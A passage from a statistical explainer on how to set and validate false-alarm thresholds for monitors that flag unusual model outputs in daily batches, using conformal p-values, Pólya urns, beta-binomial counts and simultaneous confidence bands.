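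Their main theorem is that the proportions of the colours in the urn converge with probability 1 to random limits, and that the draws are independent given those limits. This is the structure of de Finetti's theorem, with an explicit distribution for the limits. In the general case, that distribution is the Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson had recently introduced for Bayesian statistics. In the urn of ranks, every colour starts with a weight of 1, so every way of dividing the whole into n + 1 shares is equally likely.

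When the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, each share is the true proportion of normal outputs that fall into that gap of the calibration sample. The shares of the first ten gaps add up to the true flag rate, such as the 1.3% in the example of an unlucky sample. An operator never sees the shares, but the urn averages over them correctly.

### How the result came about

The work on ranks began separately from Eggenberger and Pólya's urn, in industry, when Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of quality control, asked for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. Samuel Wilks, a statistician at Princeton, answered in 1941 with tolerance limits, which are limits taken from the ordered values of a sample. He showed how large the sample must be for the limits to enclose, with a given probability, at least a given share of all future parts, whatever the distribution of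 their measurements. The cutoff at the tenth-highest calibration score is a one-sided tolerance limit.

In 1942 Wilks turned to prediction for a second sample of finite size, which is the problem an operator with a batch faces. Others soon extended the method, including Abraham Wald, Henry Scheffé and John Tukey, whose work *Order statistics* (Wilks, 1948) cites. Tukey's term "statistically equivalent blocks" describes the n + 1 gaps well.

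Emil Gumbel and Hermann von Schelling stated almost the same problem in *The Distribution of the Number of Exceedances* (1950). They asked how many of a set of future observations would exceed the observation of a given rank in a past sample. Gumbel had studied floods, and hydrologists have used such counts to predict how often a river will rise above one of the highest levels on record. Here, past floods correspond to calibration scores and future floods to the scores of a day's outputs, so the number of exceedances is the number of flags.

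In 1968 the statistician Bruce Hill turned the first step of the derivation into an assumption. He assumed that, given the values observed so far, the next observation is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps. Exchangeability is weaker, because it gives each gap a probability of 1/(n + 1) only before anyone has looked at the values. If an operator finds that the ten highest calibration scores all came from one strange conversation, they may reasonably suspect that the cutoff is too high and expect fewer than 1% of outputs to be flagged. That expectation is consistent with exchangeability but not with Hill's assumption.

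Herbert Robbins and John Whitehead connected order statistics to the Pólya urn in two papers, *Order statistics and the Pólya urn process* (1977) and *Sequential rank and the Pólya urn* (1979). The second paper uses a Pólya urn to model how the rank of one observation changes as sampling continues. In the running example, that observation is the cutoff. It starts as the tenth-highest of 999 scores and drops one place with every flag. After today's 21 flags, it is the 31st-highest of 1,999.

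Researchers in conformal prediction found the same distribution while studying a different problem. They build prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers meant to contain the true one, and want to know how often a set will miss it. A miss is mathematically the same as a flag, since both occur when a new score exceeds a cutoff taken from the calibration scores. Marques F. derived the exact distribution of the number of sets that contain the true answer by adding one case at a time, much as in the gap argument above. According to Gazin and colleagues, Huang, Jin, Candès and Leskovec obtained the same distribution in 2023, in work on graph neural networks.

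Both of these results use two colours, so they apply to a single flag rate fixed in advance. Gazin and colleagues proved the version with n + 1 colours in 2024 and recovered the earlier results by repainting the balls in two colours. The full version matters to an operator who checks a batch at several flag rates, such as 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The three counts depend on each other because they come from the same outputs and the same calibration sample, and three separate two-colour urns would not describe that dependence.

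## The number of flags to expect and where to set the alarm

The number of flags in a normal batch has a beta-binomial distribution with parameters m, k and n + 1 − k, which are 1,000, 10 and 990 in the running example. To simulate such a count, a computer first draws a flag rate from the beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, which has a mean of 1%. It then flags each of 1,000 outputs independently with that probability. The first step accounts for random variation in the calibration sample, and the second accounts for random variation in the batch.

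Rich (1968), in *The Theory of Exceedances*, derived the distribution along these lines for NASA, using wind at the launch site as the example. The data were the strongest wind of each year at Cape Kennedy from 1950 to 1966, and the second-highest of these 17 values was 60 knots. The probability that exactly one of the next four years would bring a wind above 60 knots was 27.3%. This probability depends only on the number of past years (n = 17), the number of future years (m = 4) and the threshold's rank (k = 2), so it would be the same for the second-highest of any other 17 wind speeds.

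### Mean and variance

The mean and variance of the number of flags are

mean = mα

variance = mα(1 − α) × (n + 1 + m) / (n + 2)

The mean number of flags is the same as for independent flags. The variance is the binomial variance, mα(1 − α), times a factor that increases with the batch size and decreases with the calibration sample size. In the running example, the factor is 2,000 / 1,001, just under 2, so the variance is 19.8 instead of 9.9 and the standard deviation is 4.4 instead of 3.1.

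The factor comes from small correlations between flags. In the urn, a flag on one output raises the chance of a flag on the next from k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 2), which implies a correlation of 1/(n + 2) between any two flags. That is only about 0.001 in the running example, but the variance of a sum includes a term for every pair, and a batch of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs. Together the pairs add 9.88 to the variance, about as much as the 9.9 that the outputs contribute individually.

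The formula agrees with the small case of three calibration scores and two new outputs. In that case, the probability was 10% for two flags and 30% for one, so the variance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.45. The formula also gives 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 6/5 = 0.45.

A standard deviation is not enough to set a threshold, because the distribution has a long upper tail. The correct threshold for the running example is 23, but a bell curve would give 21. On a bell curve, 1% of the probability lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and that point is 20.3 in the example.

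### A way to find the tail by drawing slips

The operator can calculate the exact probability of c or more flags without beta functions by pooling the 1,999 scores and considering only the highest ones. For example, if the cutoff is the tenth-highest calibration score, the probability of at least 19 flags depends on how many of the top 28 scores in the pool come from the calibration sample, where 28 is 10 + 19 − 1.

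- If at most nine do, at least 19 of the 28 come from the batch. The tenth-highest calibration score lies below all 28, so the monitor flags every one of those 19 or more outputs.
- If ten or more do, the cutoff is itself among the top 28. At most 18 of the 28 come from the batch, so there can be no more than 18 flags.

So at least c flags occur exactly when at most k − 1 of the top k + c − 1 pooled scores are calibration scores. Under exchangeability, the top 28 are a random draw from the pool, as if someone had written "calibration" on 999 slips of paper and "batch" on 1,000 and drawn 28 without putting any back. The number of calibration slips in such a draw has a hypergeometric distribution:

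P(at least c flags) = Σ (n choose i) × (m choose k + c − 1 − i) / (n + m choose k + c − 1), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

Here "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items from a. We can check the formula again with three calibration scores and two new outputs. Two or more flags occur only if the top two scores both come from new outputs, which has a probability of 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%, as before.

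When the batch and the calibration sample are about the same size, each slip is close to a fair coin toss. The probability of at most nine heads in 28 tosses is 4.4%, and the exact probability is 4.3%. The approximation is good enough for a first guess, but it can shift a threshold by one. It gives a 1.003% probability of 23 or more flags when the true figure is 0.96%, so an operator with a 1% limit would wrongly set the alarm at 24 flags instead of 23.

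This shortcut is established in statistics. A beta-binomial distribution with whole-number parameters is also called negative hypergeometric, and it describes the number of unmarked items drawn before a given number of marked ones. *Negative hypergeometric distribution*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the relation between this distribution and the ordinary hypergeometric, which lets people use hypergeometric tables, for instance in quality control.

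The function nhypergeom in SciPy, a scientific software library for Python, computes these values. In this report's notation, its M is the pooled size n + m, its n is the batch size, and its r is k. For example, nhypergeom.sf(18, 1999, 1000, 10) gives the probability of more than 18 flags, and nhypergeom.isf(0.01, 1999, 1000, 10) + 1 gives the alarm threshold for a 1% limit.

Without such a function, an operator can build the whole distribution from its first term, as Rich's program did to keep the numbers within a 1960s computer's range. Each probability follows from the one before:

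P(s + 1 flags) = P(s flags) × (k + s)(m − s) / [(s + 1)(n + m − k − s)]

In the running example, the probability of no flags is 0.095%. Multiplying it by 10 × 1,000 / 1,989 gives the probability of one flag, about 0.48%. A similar multiplication gives the probability of each higher count from the one before it.

### From 19 to 23

The usual threshold of 19 was meant to give a false alarm on fewer than 1% of normal days. Its actual rate is 4.3%. With one batch a day, that is about 16 false alarms a year, where the binomial calculation promised two or three. The next few thresholds have these false-alarm rates:

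| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 19 | 4.3% |
| 21 | 2.1% |
| 22 | 1.4% |
| 23 | 0.96% |

The lowest threshold that keeps the rate under 1% is therefore 23. These rates are averages over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. A later section gives the threshold for one sample that stays in use.

The exact distribution gives 21 or more flags on about one normal day in 48 (about 2% of days), or seven or eight times a year, whereas the binomial distribution gave one day in 670. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of days should therefore let the batch with 21 flags pass. An operator who had chosen a limit of 5% would investigate it.

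The same calculation works with p-values. A batch has at least 23 flags exactly when its 23rd-smallest conformal p-value is at most 1%. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) shows that each p-value in such a sorted list again has a negative hypergeometric distribution.

The operator can also fix the rank in the batch and count the calibration scores above the test score at that rank. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) uses this approach to get a single p-value for a whole batch. It takes the test score of a chosen rank, finds its place among the calibration scores, and adds up the probabilities of all places at least as extreme. Suppose the operator decides beforehand to look at the 21st-highest score of the day, and nine calibration scores are above it. The p-value of the batch is then 2.1%, the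 same number as in the table. This gives the operator a graded result instead of a yes or no. The operator must fix the rank in advance, because picking the most striking one afterwards would make the p-value too small.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) shows that ties can only shift the beta-binomial distribution of the number of flags downwards, so a threshold of 23 still gives at most 0.96% false alarms when a coarse score produces ties.

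### Why a larger batch does not help for long

Suppose the operator collects more outputs before judging, raising the batch to 10,000 but keeping the same 999 calibration scores. The expected number of flags is 100, and the binomial standard deviation is 9.9. The binomial threshold for a 1% limit is 125.

The variance factor is now 11,000 / 1,001, or about 11, so the true standard deviation is 33. The false-alarm rate at the binomial threshold of 125 is the chance that nine or fewer of the top 10 + 125 − 1 = 134 scores in the pool are calibration scores. On average about 12 are, and the chance of nine or fewer is 21%, so about one normal batch in five triggers a false alarm. The correct threshold is 192, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.99%.

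The share of the batch that is flagged makes the reason clearer than the count does. Dividing the variance of the count by m² gives

variance of the flagged share = α(1 − α) × [(n + 1) / (m(n + 2)) + 1 / (n + 2)]

The first term is very nearly 1/m and comes from the batch. The second comes from the calibration sample and does not contain m at all. Angelopoulos and Bates summarise the result by noting that the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n or m, whichever is smaller. The table shows what this means with 999 calibration scores and a 1% limit on false alarms:

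| Batch size | Standard deviation of the flagged share | Binomial threshold | False-alarm rate at that threshold | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04% | 5 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.44% | 19 | 4.3% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.33% | 125 | 21% | 192 |

When the calibration sample is much larger than the batch, as in the top row, the uncertainty about the cutoff hardly matters and the textbook binomial calculation is fine. When the two are about the same size, each contributes half the variance, and the standard deviation is about 41% larger than the binomial one. When the batch is much larger, nearly all the variance comes from the calibration sample (91% for a batch of 10,000).

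In that last case, as in the urn with a single calibration score, more outputs only give a more precise estimate of the share above the cutoff. The operator can't tell from them whether a share of 1.3% comes from a change in the traffic or from an unlucky calibration sample.

As a share of the batch, the correct threshold falls from 2.3% for 1,000 outputs to 1.92% for 10,000. For a batch of unlimited size it would be 1.87%, because one calibration sample in a hundred gives a cutoff that flags more than 1.87% of normal outputs. Increasing the batch beyond 10,000 therefore lowers the threshold by at most 0.05 percentage points.

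The binomial rule gets worse as the batch grows, because it wrongly assumes that the flagged share settles at 1%. In a huge batch it would raise an alarm whenever the true share is even slightly above 1%, which is the case for about 46% of calibration samples. An operator who responds to such alarms by collecting larger batches for confirmation will get more alarms.

### How many calibration scores are enough

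Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration scores are enough for most purposes. In their example, α is 10%, and the true rate with 1,000 scores usually lies between 8% and 12%. The advice does not apply to a flag rate of 1%. With 999 scores, the true rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration samples, so it can be off by half or more.

The relative error of the flag rate is about one over the square root of k, the rank of the cutoff. With an α of 10%, about 100 calibration scores lie at or above the cutoff, so the relative error is about 10%. With an α of 1%, only ten do, and the error rises to about 32%.

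Marques F. has published a table of required calibration sizes. For an α of 5%, keeping the rate within one percentage point with 95% probability requires 1,806 scores, and keeping it within half a point requires 7,278. For an α of 10% and a margin of one point, 3,448 scores are required.

The guarantee behind these numbers applies to an infinite batch of future normal outputs, not to the batch from a given day. With 1,806 scores and an α of 5%, at least 95 in 100 calibration samples give a cutoff that flags between 4% and 6% of the infinite batch. The other samples may give a cutoff outside that range, and the operator can't tell which kind they have. Even with a good cutoff, the share flagged each day varies more. With 1,000 outputs a day, it would fall outside the range on about one normal day in five, mostly because of random variation between batches.

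The table stops at an α of 5%, and its margins, which are in percentage points, mean less at lower rates. A margin of one point around 1% would allow anything from no flags to twice as many as intended. A relative margin is more useful. To keep the true rate within a fraction r of α with a probability of 95%, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ 3.84 × (1 − α) / (α r²)

For a margin of 20%, the formula gives about 9,500 scores at an α of 1% and about 1,825 at an α of 5%. The second figure is close to the 1,806 in the table, where one percentage point is also a fifth of the rate. For a margin of 10%, an operator with an α of 1% would need about 38,000 scores.

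A batch alarm does not have to meet any of these margins to keep its promise on false alarms. The exact distribution already includes the error in the cutoff, so a threshold of 23 is correct with 999 scores. A larger calibration sample makes it possible to use a lower threshold, and therefore to notice smaller changes. For an α of 1% and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the standard deviations and thresholds are as follows:

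| Calibration scores | Standard deviation, batch of 1,000 | Threshold | Standard deviation, batch of 10,000 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10.4 | 48 | 99.5 | 457 |
| 999 | 4.4 | 23 | 33.0 | 192 |
| 9,999 | 3.3 | 19 | 14.1 | 136 |
| 99,999 | 3.2 | 19 | 10.4 | 126 |
| No calibration error | 3.1 | 19 | 9.9 | 125 |

The sample of 99 is the smallest that allows any flags at this rate. Its cutoff is the highest calibration score, which varies so much that the alarm threshold has to be nearly five times the expected number of flags. A sample of 9,999 makes the usual threshold of 19 correct for a batch of 1,000, but only narrowly, with a false-alarm rate of 0.985%. Increasing the sample to 99,999 brings no further gain for that batch size, but it lowers the threshold for a batch of 10,000 from 136 to 126.

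Computing 99,999 scores takes little compute for most monitors, but finding that many normal, recent outputs can be harder. An operator who logs only 1,000 outputs a day would have to go back 100 days, and a sample from that long a period may no longer resemble today's traffic. It is better to draw more outputs from the same recent weeks, if the service has enough of them. Otherwise, a smaller sample with a higher threshold is probably safer, because the formula accounts for a small sample but not for an outdated one.

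### A recipe

An operator can put these results together as follows.

1. Choose the nominal flag rate α and the batch size m. Their product is the number of flags on an average normal day. With an α of 1% and 1,000 outputs, it is 10.

2. Choose how often a normal batch may raise a false alarm. A limit of 1% on daily batches means up to three or four a year on average. Someone who runs ten monitors and wants to stay under 1% for all of them together can give each a limit of 0.1%. In the running example, that raises the threshold from 23 to 29.

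3. Choose the calibration size n. It must be at least 1/α − 1, and it is convenient to make α(n + 1) a whole number. With a calibration sample about five times the size of the batch, the standard deviation is only about 10% above the binomial one. For a batch of 1,000, 4,999 scores give a standard deviation of 3.4 and a threshold of 20. If fewer scores are available, use them and accept the higher threshold. If more outputs can be scored than the plan requires, put them into the calibration sample before enlarging the batch beyond it.

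4. Find the threshold c. Start about three standard deviations above the mean and compute the probability that at most k − 1 of the top k + c − 1 pooled scores are calibration scores. Raise or lower c until it is the smallest number for which this probability is below the limit. Do this before looking at the batch.

5. Test the software on mock batches from 1,000 random splits of old data. According to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, the average number of flags over R such splits has the standard deviation of a single count divided by the square root of R. In the running example that is 0.14, so an average below 9.6 or above 10.4 almost certainly means an error in the code, or many tied scores if it is too low. About ten of the 1,000 mock batches should reach the threshold of 23.

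## Bounds that hold for every flag rate at once

The recipe fixes the flag rate before anyone looks at the batch, but operators often look at the scores first. Suppose 15 of today's 21 flags have p-values of at most 0.5%. At a rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is 23, so the batch passes. At a rate of 0.5%, the threshold under the exact law is 15, so an operator who tried that rate next would get an alarm.

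Each of the two thresholds gives a false alarm on just under 1% of normal days. An operator who checks both gets a false alarm on about 1.6% of normal days, because some days reach one threshold but not the other. Checking more flag rates raises this percentage further. An operator who moves the cutoff until the batch looks its worst therefore needs a limit that holds for all flag rates at once.

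Let F(α) be the share of the batch with a p-value of at most α. As α goes from 0 to 1, F(α) traces a rising curve, and for a normal batch its average height at each possible p-value α is α itself. The operator wants a margin λ that a normal batch rarely exceeds anywhere:

P(F(α) − α > λ for some α) ≤ δ

Here δ is the accepted rate of false alarms, 1% in the running example. The line α + λ is the upper edge of a band, and a normal batch has a 99% probability of staying under it at every flag rate at once. The operator can therefore choose the rate after seeing the scores.

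### A concentration bound

Gazin and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable scores without ties,

P(F(α) − α > λ for some α) ≤ [1 + 2√(2π) λτ / √(n + m)] × exp(−2τλ²), where τ = nm / (n + m)

The number τ acts as an effective sample size. It is about 500 in the running example and never exceeds the smaller of n and m. Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives a λ of about 0.079. At an α of 1%, the band therefore allows 10 + 79 = 89 flags, whereas the alarm threshold under the exact law is 23.

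The proof rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For N independent draws, it limits the chance that the observed curve rises more than x above the true one anywhere to exp(−2Nx²). Gazin and colleagues can treat the scores as independent because only the ranks matter, and they use the inequality twice:

1. The calibration sample may give cutoffs that are too low. Let Z be the largest amount by which the true flag rate exceeds the nominal one at any α. The chance that Z is above z is at most exp(−2nz²).
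2. Given the calibration sample, the batch may contain more high scores than the true rates imply. The chance that this adds more than λ − Z anywhere is at most exp(−2m(λ − Z)²).
3. Averaging the second bound over the possible values of Z gives the result.

The effective sample size τ comes from the most likely way to reach a total excess of λ. If the calibration sample contributes z and the batch λ − z, the two exponents add up to −2[nz² + m(λ − z)²]. The sum is closest to zero when z = mλ/(n + m), where it equals −2τλ². The factor in front of the exponential, about 5.4 in the running example, comes from adding up the other splits.

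### The narrowest band of constant width

*Asymptotics for conformal inference* (Gazin, 2024), a later paper by one of the three, shows how much of this margin is necessary. It proves that, as n and m grow, √τ × (F(α) − α) approaches a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero. The curve rises above x somewhere with probability exp(−2x²), which is the concentration bound without the factor in front. For a probability of 1%, x is 1.52, and dividing by √τ gives a λ of 0.068, so the band allows about 78 flags at an α of 1%. Gazin measures the largest deviation in either direction, which follows the Kolmogorov distribution and would give 83 flags, but an alarm for too many flags needs only the upper side.

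A limit law is an approximation, but in the running example we can check it exactly. Go down the joint ranking of the 1,999 scores and draw a path that steps up for each batch score and down for each calibration score. It ends at height 1. Some flag count is at least a above its mean exactly when the path reaches height a + 1. If we mirror the rest of the path from the point where it first gets there, each such ranking matches exactly one path with 1,000 + a steps up and 999 − a steps down. Counting those paths gives

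P(some count is at least a above its mean) = 999/1,001 × 998/1,002 × … × (1,000 − a)/(1,000 + a)

The result is 1.05% for a = 67 and 0.91% for a = 68. The smallest constant margin is therefore 68 flags, which puts the alarm at 78 when α is 1%. With the concentration bound, the alarm comes at 90 flags, and the actual false-alarm rate over all α is only 0.15%.

The mirror argument is much older than conformal prediction. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, trace it to André and mention that Bachelier used repeated reflections of random walks in 1901. They study the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. For samples of equal size, they show that the two-sided probability is at most 2exp(−2x²) once each has at least 458 values. Greene and Wellner (2015), in *Finite sampling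 inequalities*, prove a one-sided version for equal sizes that is almost exactly exp(−2x²). Neither bound has a factor like 5.4, so that factor is probably a by-product of the proof by Gazin and colleagues. For unequal sizes, Wei and Dudley have only a conjecture, checked by computer for samples of up to 200.

Even the narrowest constant margin is far too wide for a monitor. The flagged share has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points at an α of 1% and 2.2 points at 50%, so a margin of 6.8 points is about 15 standard deviations at 1% but only about three at 50%. On a normal day, the chance of 78 or more flags at 1% is less than one in 100 trillion. Nearly all the false alarms with this margin come from rates in the middle of the range, where no operator would set a monitor.

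### Bands that narrow at small rates

The Simes inequality gives a band that starts at zero. For a normal batch, the chance that F(α) reaches α/δ at any rate is at most δ. With a δ of 1%, an alarm requires F(α) to reach 100 times α. That means all 1,000 outputs at an α of 1%, and 100 flags even at 0.1%, the smallest possible rate. The band is more useful with a δ of 20%, which lowers the multiple to 5. At an α of 1%, the alarm then comes at 50 flags, compared with 65 for the concentration bound. Gazin and colleagues likewise find that the Simes band is better only at very small rates, and that its advantage shrinks as the required confidence rises. Its width grows with 1/δ, while the width of their own band grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ.

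A band that starts a little above zero does much better, and one such band is simple enough to work out by hand. We go down the ranking again, but add 1 for each batch score and subtract 2 for each calibration score. We raise the alarm if the total ever reaches 10.

Near the top of the ranking, each score is about equally likely to come from the batch or the calibration sample. Let r be the chance that the total ever rises one point above its current value. The next score either adds that point or subtracts two, leaving three to climb, so r = 1/2 + r³/2, whose solution below 1 is 0.618. The chance of ever climbing ten points is therefore 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.8%, and drawing without replacement makes it slightly lower.

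This alarm goes off when the flag count at any rate reaches twice its mean plus 8. At an α of 1%, that is 28 flags, only five more than under the exact law. The table gives the alarm thresholds for the running example with a 1% limit on false alarms. The first column of thresholds is valid only for a single rate the operator chose in advance, while the other columns hold for all rates at once.

| Flag rate | Exact law | Twice the mean plus 8 | Narrowest constant margin | Concentration bound |
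|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 69 | 81 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 18 | 73 | 85 |
| 1% | 23 | 28 | 78 | 90 |
| 5% | 76 | 108 | 118 | 130 |
| 10% | 134 | 208 | 168 | 180 |

Today's batch has 15 flags at the 0.5% rate and 21 at the 1% rate. Both counts are below the sloping band, so the operator who looked for a more suspicious rate has no cause for alarm at either one.

For other shapes or sample sizes, simulation is easier than algebra. Gazin and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to their formula. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, develop it into a full method. With the sizes of the running example, it works like this:

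1. Draw 1,999 random numbers, treat the first 999 as calibration scores and the rest as a batch, and compute the curve F. It has the same distribution as the curve of any normal batch.
2. At each α, divide the excess F(α) − α by a function that sets the shape of the band, and record the largest result.
3. Do this 999 times, sort the recorded values, and use the 990th as the cutoff for the real batch.

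Song and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a band from B simulations holds with probability between 1 − δ and 1 − δ + 1/(B + 1), which here is between 99% and 99.1%. The guarantee doesn't require many simulations because, as with a conformal p-value, the value from a normal batch is equally likely to have any rank among the simulated values. With few simulations, though, the cutoff varies more from one run to the next.

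Dividing by a constant gives a band of constant width. Dividing by √(α(1 − α)), as the higher criticism statistic does, makes the width proportional to the standard deviation. But the most extreme values then tend to occur at the smallest rates, which raises the cutoff for all the others. Song and colleagues therefore also use a truncated version that covers only rates from 1% to 99% and keeps the limit flat below 1%. An operator interested in a rate of 0.5% should start the range lower.

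They compared the shapes with 100 calibration scores, batches of 100 and 90% confidence. The truncated version stayed closest to the simulated curves over most of the range, although the constant width was slightly better near 50%. A fourth shape, based on the Berk–Jones likelihood statistic, was competitive only at rates below about 10%. The simulated band of constant width was visibly narrower than the one from the formula of Gazin and colleagues. The operator has to choose the shape before seeing the batch, because otherwise the stated confidence is no longer guaranteed.

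### How many flagged outputs can be normal

Suppose a batch has 60 flags at a flag rate of 1%. That count triggers an alarm under both the exact law and the sloping band, and the next question is how many of the 60 flagged outputs are novel. A band can give a lower limit on that number if the normal outputs in the batch are still exchangeable with the calibration sample.

Song and colleagues use an imaginary batch in which a normal output replaces each novel one. The original normal outputs keep their p-values, so at least as many normal outputs are flagged in the imaginary batch as in the real one. The imaginary batch also follows the urn's law, so the band applies to it. At a 1% flag rate, the sloping band allows at most 27 flags. So with 99% confidence, at most 27 of the 60 flagged outputs in the real batch are normal and at least 33 are novel. The concentration bound allows up to 89 normal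 outputs, more than the 60 flagged, so it doesn't guarantee that any are novel. An operator who had chosen the 1% rate in advance could use the exact law instead and conclude that at least 38 are novel.

Two refinements can tighten the limit. The first uses the limit at a lower flag rate. Suppose 60 outputs are flagged at 1%, and 52 of them are also flagged at 0.5%, where the band allows at most 17 normal ones. Even if the other eight are all normal, the 60 flags include at most 17 + 8 = 25 normal outputs. The second limits the number of normal outputs in the whole batch. Their p-values are spread fairly evenly, so a batch with few large p-values can't contain many normal outputs, and when there are fewer normal outputs, the band allows fewer of them to be flagged. In simulations by Song and colleagues, using both refinements always gave the tightest bound.

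Gazin and colleagues tested their bound at 80% confidence on Shuttle, a public data set with nine measurements per case. They used 2,000 calibration cases and a batch of 1,500 normal and 300 novel cases. They scored the cases in two ways, with a model of normal data only and with AdaDetect, which also learns from the batch. The bound stayed above the true share of normal cases among those flagged at every cutoff, and both the share and the bound were lower with AdaDetect.

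The bound is still loose with these sample sizes. A perfect score at a flag rate of 1% would flag all 300 novel cases and about 15 normal ones, so normal cases would make up about 5% of the flags. Without the second refinement, the formula guarantees only that at most 90 of those 315 flagged cases (29%) are normal.

Song and colleagues tested their simulated bands in two settings with a target of 90% confidence. In the first, they generated batches of 1,000 artificial cases, 10% of them novel, and used 1,000 calibration cases. The bound was above the true share at all cutoffs in 96 of 100 trials. In the second, they used 30,060 measured pairs of drugs and disease targets, and the task was to pick out the pairs that bind strongly. The bound held in 92 of 100 trials.

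They also imitated an analyst who starts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit on the expected share of false picks and raises the limit five percentage points at a time until the procedure selects at least 5% of the cases. The true share of false picks exceeded the final limit but stayed below the band's bound. The procedure's guarantee applies only to a limit chosen in advance.

For a limit chosen in advance, Gazin gives a large-sample margin for the share of false picks that actually occurs. Suppose the procedure, with a limit of 10%, selects 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the running example. For 99% confidence, the margin is

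0.1 × √[(1/1,000 + 1/999) × 0.99/0.01] × 2.33 ≈ 0.10

so about 20 of the 100 may be normal, twice the average that the procedure promises. The margin relies on a bell curve, which has already proved too optimistic for so few expected flags, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

All these bounds apply to outputs above some cutoff. An operator may instead want a bound for the outputs of one customer they noticed in the data. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a lower limit on the number of novel cases in any subset, even one chosen after looking at the data. It uses closed testing, which in principle tests every possible group of outputs for at least one novel case. For the batch as a whole, the limit is the batch size minus the size of the largest group in which the test finds no evidence of novelty.

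### When to use the exact law and when to use a band

An operator who can commit to one flag rate should use the exact law, since no band gives a lower threshold at that rate. Song and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their method, that bounds that hold at all cutoffs can be conservative at any particular one.

For a few flag rates, dividing the limit on false alarms among them is enough, as with several monitors. With alarms at 0.5%, 1% and 5%, each rate gets a limit of a third of a percent, which raises the threshold at 1% from 23 to 26. This works no matter how the three counts depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the three chances.

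A band is worth its higher threshold when people will explore the scores before choosing a cutoff, or when they want to keep adjusting a list of suspicious outputs. A monitor's band should narrow at small flag rates. The concentration bound is mainly useful for theory and for quick estimates with very large samples, since simulating 1,999 random numbers 999 times takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. No band protects an operator who tries several monitors on the same batch and reports the most alarming result, because each monitor ranks the outputs differently and so produces its own curve.

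## One calibration sample, many batches

The false-alarm rate of 0.96% at a threshold of 23 is an average over calibration samples. An operator who collects 999 scores once and uses them for a year keeps the same cutoff, so if the cutoff is too low, it stays too low all year.

The urn's law therefore gives an average guarantee. A guarantee for one calibration sample needs two probabilities, because no method can exclude a very unlucky draw. In the form Hulsman uses, the true error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample. Wilks's tolerance limits give the same kind of guarantee.

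### The true flag rate

Suppose normal scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let q be the share of all normal outputs that score above the operator's cutoff. Each of the 999 calibration scores has some share of normal outputs scoring above it. These shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and q is the tenth-smallest of them, so q follows a beta distribution with parameters k = 10 and n + 1 − k = 990. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) use this distribution in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* to show how far q for one calibration sample can stray from the average.

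For nine calibration samples in ten, q lies between 0.54% and 1.57%. Once the sample is fixed, the number of flags in a normal batch is binomial with probability q, and the counts on different days are independent. Each operator therefore has a personal false-alarm rate:

| Share of calibration samples with a lower q | True flag rate q | False-alarm rate at threshold 23 | False-alarm rate at threshold 26 |
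|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.97% | 0.017% | 0.001% |
| 75% | 1.19% | 0.26% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 1.57% | 4.7% | 0.98% |
| 99% | 1.87% | 19% | 6.2% |

With a threshold of 23, the median operator has one false alarm in about 16 years of daily batches. Two-thirds of operators have fewer than one in 1,000 days. About one in seven has false alarms on more than 1% of batches, and nearly one in twenty has them on 5% or more. That last group accounts for most of the 0.96% average.

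With a 1% false-alarm rate, hardly any operator who keeps one calibration sample would see one false alarm per hundred days. In a year of normal days, the expected number of false alarms is 3.5, whether the operator draws a fresh sample every day or uses one all year. With fresh samples, only about 3% of years would pass without a false alarm. With one sample for the whole year, about 70% of operators have none, while one in twenty has 17 or more on average. With a fixed sample, false alarms also come in clusters. After one, the chance of another on the next normal day is roughly 15%, because the first is evidence that the cutoff is low.

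### The same problem in factories

Industrial statisticians met this problem in control charts. A factory measures a few parts at regular intervals, plots a summary of them, and investigates when the summary crosses a limit set from an earlier reference sample. Distribution-free precedence and exceedance charts count the new measurements that lie beyond a chosen value in the ranked reference sample, which is the same statistic as the number of flags.

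The usual measure of a chart is its average run length, the mean number of samples until a false alarm. According to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026), theory often treats the limits as known, but in practice they are estimated from one reference sample. Given that sample, the average run length is one divided by the resulting false-alarm probability. According to the review, estimated limits can produce more early false alarms even when the average run length increases.

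The batch alarm is an extreme case of this. With a threshold of 23, the average run length is about 5,800 days for the median operator and 21 days for the one at the 95% mark, but the average over all calibration samples is infinite. When q is very small, the run length grows like 1/q²³ while the beta density shrinks only like q⁹, so rare samples with an extremely high cutoff dominate the average. An operator who relied on that average would never expect the alarm to go off, even though it could do so about every three weeks.

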